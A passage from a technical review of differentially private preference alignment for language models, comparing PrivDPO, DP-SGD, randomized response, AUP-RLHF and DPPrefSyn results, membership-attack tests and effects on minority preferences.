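For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on new pairs fell from 64.8% without privacy to 63.6% at ε = 1 and 59.4% at ε = 0.5. Since guessing gives 50%, the model kept about 92% of its advantage over chance at ε = 1 and 64% at ε = 0.5. Two other models lost similar amounts. The large dataset helps explain the small loss at ε = 1. If the theoretical rate Chowdhury and colleagues derived for simpler models applies here, 161,000 labels with the noise added at ε = 1 are about as informative as 34,000 clean ones.

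Accuracy may understate how much privacy protection affects the answers users read. At ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 chose the private model's answers over the non-private model's in 40% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the language model. Equal quality would give 50%.

Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with DP-SGD, which protects the whole pair. Even at ε = 16, accuracy was only 55%, compared with 64% without privacy. Training took six times as long because DP-SGD processes each example's gradient separately. Cho and Sun's higher score at a much smaller ε suggests that whole-pair privacy can be workable, and that much of the lost accuracy came from adding noise to billions of parameters. But the two experiments used different models and measures.

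### Survey answers about values

In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, democracy and gender equality. They reworded each of 94 questions 20 times and trained language models to predict the median answer. They measured error from 0 for a correct prediction to 1 for a prediction at the opposite end of the answer scale.

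For Qwen3.5-9B, the error was 0.0917 without privacy. The best result with randomized response was 0.0891, and the best with DP-SGD was 0.1453, 58% higher than without privacy. Randomized response, the label-level method, was clearly more accurate, but both best results come from settings with almost no privacy. The DP-SGD result used ε = 513. Randomized response used ε = 16, which almost certainly left all 1,500 training labels unchanged, since the chance of changing even one is about 1 in 2,000 for questions with four possible answers.

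A second test, on a collection of opinion surveys called GlobalOpinionQA, is more informative. It measured how closely the model's answers matched the distribution of human answers, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The score rose from 0.686 before training to 0.843 after non-private training. With randomized response, it reached 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5, so private training kept about 39% and 96% of the non-private gain.

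The rewordings in the first test create another problem, because all 20 versions of a question have the same answer. Qi and colleagues describe randomized response as acting on each training record. If it randomizes the 20 copies of the answer separately, an attacker who can recover the noisy labels can compare them. At ε = 1 with four options, the true answer would appear in about 9.5 copies on average and each wrong answer in 3.5, so the most common label would usually be the true one. By group privacy, the guarantee for the answer itself would weaken from ε = 1 to ε = 20. Drawing one random label for each question and using it for all 20 versions would avoid this.

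### Hiding all of a user's choices

Zhang and colleagues' AUP-RLHF protects all of a user's labels together, but not the text. They tested it on film-review sentiment, with 2,500 users and 10 comparisons per user, and on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 comparisons per user. It earned higher rewards than the other user-level methods on the sentiment task, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries more often.

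AUP-RLHF did better than other private methods, but it did not always improve the model. In the summarization tests with Gemma-2-2B, it beat the model from before preference training in 63% of comparisons at ε = 8, but in only 39% at ε = 3. At ε = 3, every private method produced worse summaries than the model did before preference training.

AUP-RLHF's advantage over ordinary user-level DP-SGD also disappeared under stronger privacy. With 50 comparisons per user, AUP-RLHF needed noise of 0.46 at ε = 3, while DP-SGD needed 1.18. At ε = 1, they needed 2.43 and 2.40, respectively.

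Each user in these tests was probably an artificial group of comparisons, since the sentiment labels reflect a text's tone rather than anyone's taste. If so, the users differed only by chance, and the tests could not show how often conflicting tastes would make AUP-RLHF stop training or drop users in the minority.

### Private models for clusters of taste

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, allow for different tastes. Their method, DPPrefSyn, uses private comparisons to create artificial ones:

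1. It subtracts the numbers representing the rejected answer from those representing the preferred answer.
2. It groups comparisons whose differences point in similar directions, using noisy versions of standard methods.
3. It trains a small reward model for each cluster with DP-SGD.
4. A language model writes several answers to each of a set of public prompts.
5. For each prompt, the method picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and uses that cluster's reward model to choose the best and worst answers.

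Developers can then use the artificial pairs to train any policy without further privacy loss. With Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's data, DPO had a GPT-4o-judged win rate of 56.5% on the artificial pairs at ε = 2, compared with 37.0% on the real pairs. Noise cannot explain an improvement that large. Much of it probably comes from the new answers, which may be better examples than those in the original dataset, so these figures do not measure the performance lost to privacy protection.

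### The results side by side

The table gives selected results. A dash means that the work gives no directly comparable number for non-private training.

| Experiment | Model and data | Unit of protection | ε | Measure | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, IMDB | One record | 1 | Average reward | 3.32 | 0.71 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, IMDB | One record | 4 | Average reward | 3.32 | 3.20 |
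| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Reddit summaries | All of a user's labels | 3 | Wins against starting model | – | 39% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Reddit summaries | All of a user's labels | 8 | Wins against starting model | – | 63% |
| Cho and Sun | Gemma-2B-IT, HH-RLHF | One preference pair | 0.5 | Correct on new pairs | – | 58.9% |
| Cho and Sun | Gemma-2B-IT, HH-RLHF | One preference pair | 2 | Correct on new pairs | – | 59.7% |
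| Jiang and colleagues, PrivDPO | Qwen2.5-3B, HH-RLHF | One label | 0.5 | Correct on new pairs | 64.8% | 59.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues, PrivDPO | Qwen2.5-3B, HH-RLHF | One label | 1 | Correct on new pairs | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, DP-SGD | Qwen2.5-3B, HH-RLHF | One preference pair | 16 | Correct on new pairs | 64% | 55% |
| Qi and colleagues, randomized response | Qwen3.5-9B, World Values Survey | One label | 16 | Error (lower is better) | 0.0917 | 0.0891 |
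| Qi and colleagues, DP-SGD | Qwen3.5-9B, World Values Survey | One record | 513 | Error (lower is better) | 0.0917 | 0.1453 |
| Gao and Yang | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | One preference pair | 2 | Win rate | 37.0% | 56.5% |

The same ε can give different protection in different rows. For a person with 50 labels, AUP-RLHF at ε = 8 gives a stronger guarantee than PrivDPO at ε = 1. PrivDPO's budget covers one label, so its guarantees add up to ε = 50 for that person, while AUP-RLHF's budget of 8 covers all 50 labels. Cho and Sun's guarantee at ε = 2 hides the text of a conversation, which the other two don't do at any ε.

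Qi and colleagues add that ε can mean different things even when the unit is the same. Randomized response sets its ε exactly, whereas the ε for DP-SGD is an upper limit that may overstate the true leakage.

### Did the noise stop an attack?

Jiang and colleagues attacked their own private models. The attacker knows both answers in a pair and guesses that the person preferred the one the trained model scores higher. Many guesses succeed without memorization because some answers are plainly better. The researchers therefore measured how much training improved the attack on training pairs and subtracted how much it improved the attack on new pairs.

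On Anthropic's data, this memorization advantage was 9.76 percentage points for ordinary DPO and 0.01 for PrivDPO at ε = 0.5. On two other datasets, it fell from 7.36 to 0.51 and from 9.58 to 0.85. The noise clearly helped, but the attack was weak. If the model was equally good at both sets of pairs before training, ordinary DPO's 9.76-point advantage corresponds to a simple membership attack with a balanced accuracy of only about 55%. An average could also hide a few badly exposed people. The privacy guarantee is less reassuring than the attack results, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker who starts with even odds could still guess a label correctly up to 62% of the time.

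Qi and colleagues attacked only models trained without privacy protection, to show why it was needed. Their attacker tried to tell which region a survey record came from. Cho and Sun, and Zhang and colleagues, relied on their formal guarantees. These results therefore don't show whether the experiments used more noise than real attacks required, or whether a larger ε would have been safe enough for users with many comparisons.

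### Who loses the accuracy?

In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for groups with little training data. They tested image and language models, not reward models, but DP-SGD's clipping and noise could both have the same effect on reward models trained on preference data.

Suppose 90 people prefer warm answers and 10 prefer brief ones, and a reward model has a single weight for warmth. Let P be the probability it gives to the warm answer. Each person in the majority pushes the weight up by 1 − P, and each person in the minority pushes it down by P. Without clipping, the pushes balance at P = 0.9, since 90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9. If clipping limits each push to 0.5, the minority's total push is only 5. The weight then rises until the majority's total push also falls to 5, at P = 0.944, so the model overstates the 90% preference for warm answers.

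Noise adds to the problem when a minority's preferences depend on a feature that doesn't affect the majority's. In a batch with 61 pairs from the majority and 3 from the minority, where each pair pushes its group's feature by 0.2, the total pushes are 12.2 and 0.6. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 barely affects the first total but is usually larger than the second.

The privacy guarantee also directly limits how much a model can learn from unusual choices. Suppose models trained without a person's pair give that person's choice an average probability of 10%. With ε = 1 for that pair, and ignoring δ, training on it can raise this average to at most 27%. The memorization study on PRISM and Community Alignment found that reward models fitted choices such as short answers or refusals largely by memorizing them. Private training would prevent much of that. A model can still learn an unusual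 taste if enough people share it, but if someone's taste is nearly unique, a shared model cannot learn it while giving that person strong privacy.

DPPrefSyn's effect on small groups is easier to see, because it discards clusters with too few comparisons. Each comparison in a small cluster has more influence on the reward model, so the smallest cluster determines how much noise the privacy guarantee requires. Discarding that cluster protects accuracy for everyone else, but the system then learns nothing from the people with rare tastes who contributed its data.

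Flipping labels, by contrast, shrinks the majority in the reported labels, so a model that does not correct for the flips will underestimate it. Qi and colleagues saw something similar on GlobalOpinionQA. With little privacy, their models gave the most likely answer an average probability of 0.75, compared with a target of 0.58. With strong privacy, that average was below 0.51. The noise made the answers more varied, but this random variety does not show that the models learned any minority's views.

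All the scores in the table are averages, so they don't show how the loss was distributed across users. This matters most for user-conditioned reward models, which are meant to serve people whom a single reward model serves badly. Suppose conditioning on the user raises accuracy for 5% of users from 40% to 70%. If privacy noise erased that gain, average accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points, close to PrivDPO's loss at ε = 1. A developer who saw only the average might conclude that the noise had done almost no harm.

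### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained a reward model that uses a person's profile or vector under user-level or joint differential privacy. DPPrefSyn comes closest because it trains separate reward models for different tastes. But it clusters comparisons rather than people, so one person's choices can fall into several clusters, and its privacy guarantee covers only one comparison at a time. The policy trained on its artificial pairs also gives everyone the same kind of answers, and larger clusters influence those answers more.

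AUP-RLHF, by contrast, protects all of a user's labels but trains one reward model for everybody. Cho and Sun list privately combining several reward models as future work, and Jiang and colleagues list user-level protection.
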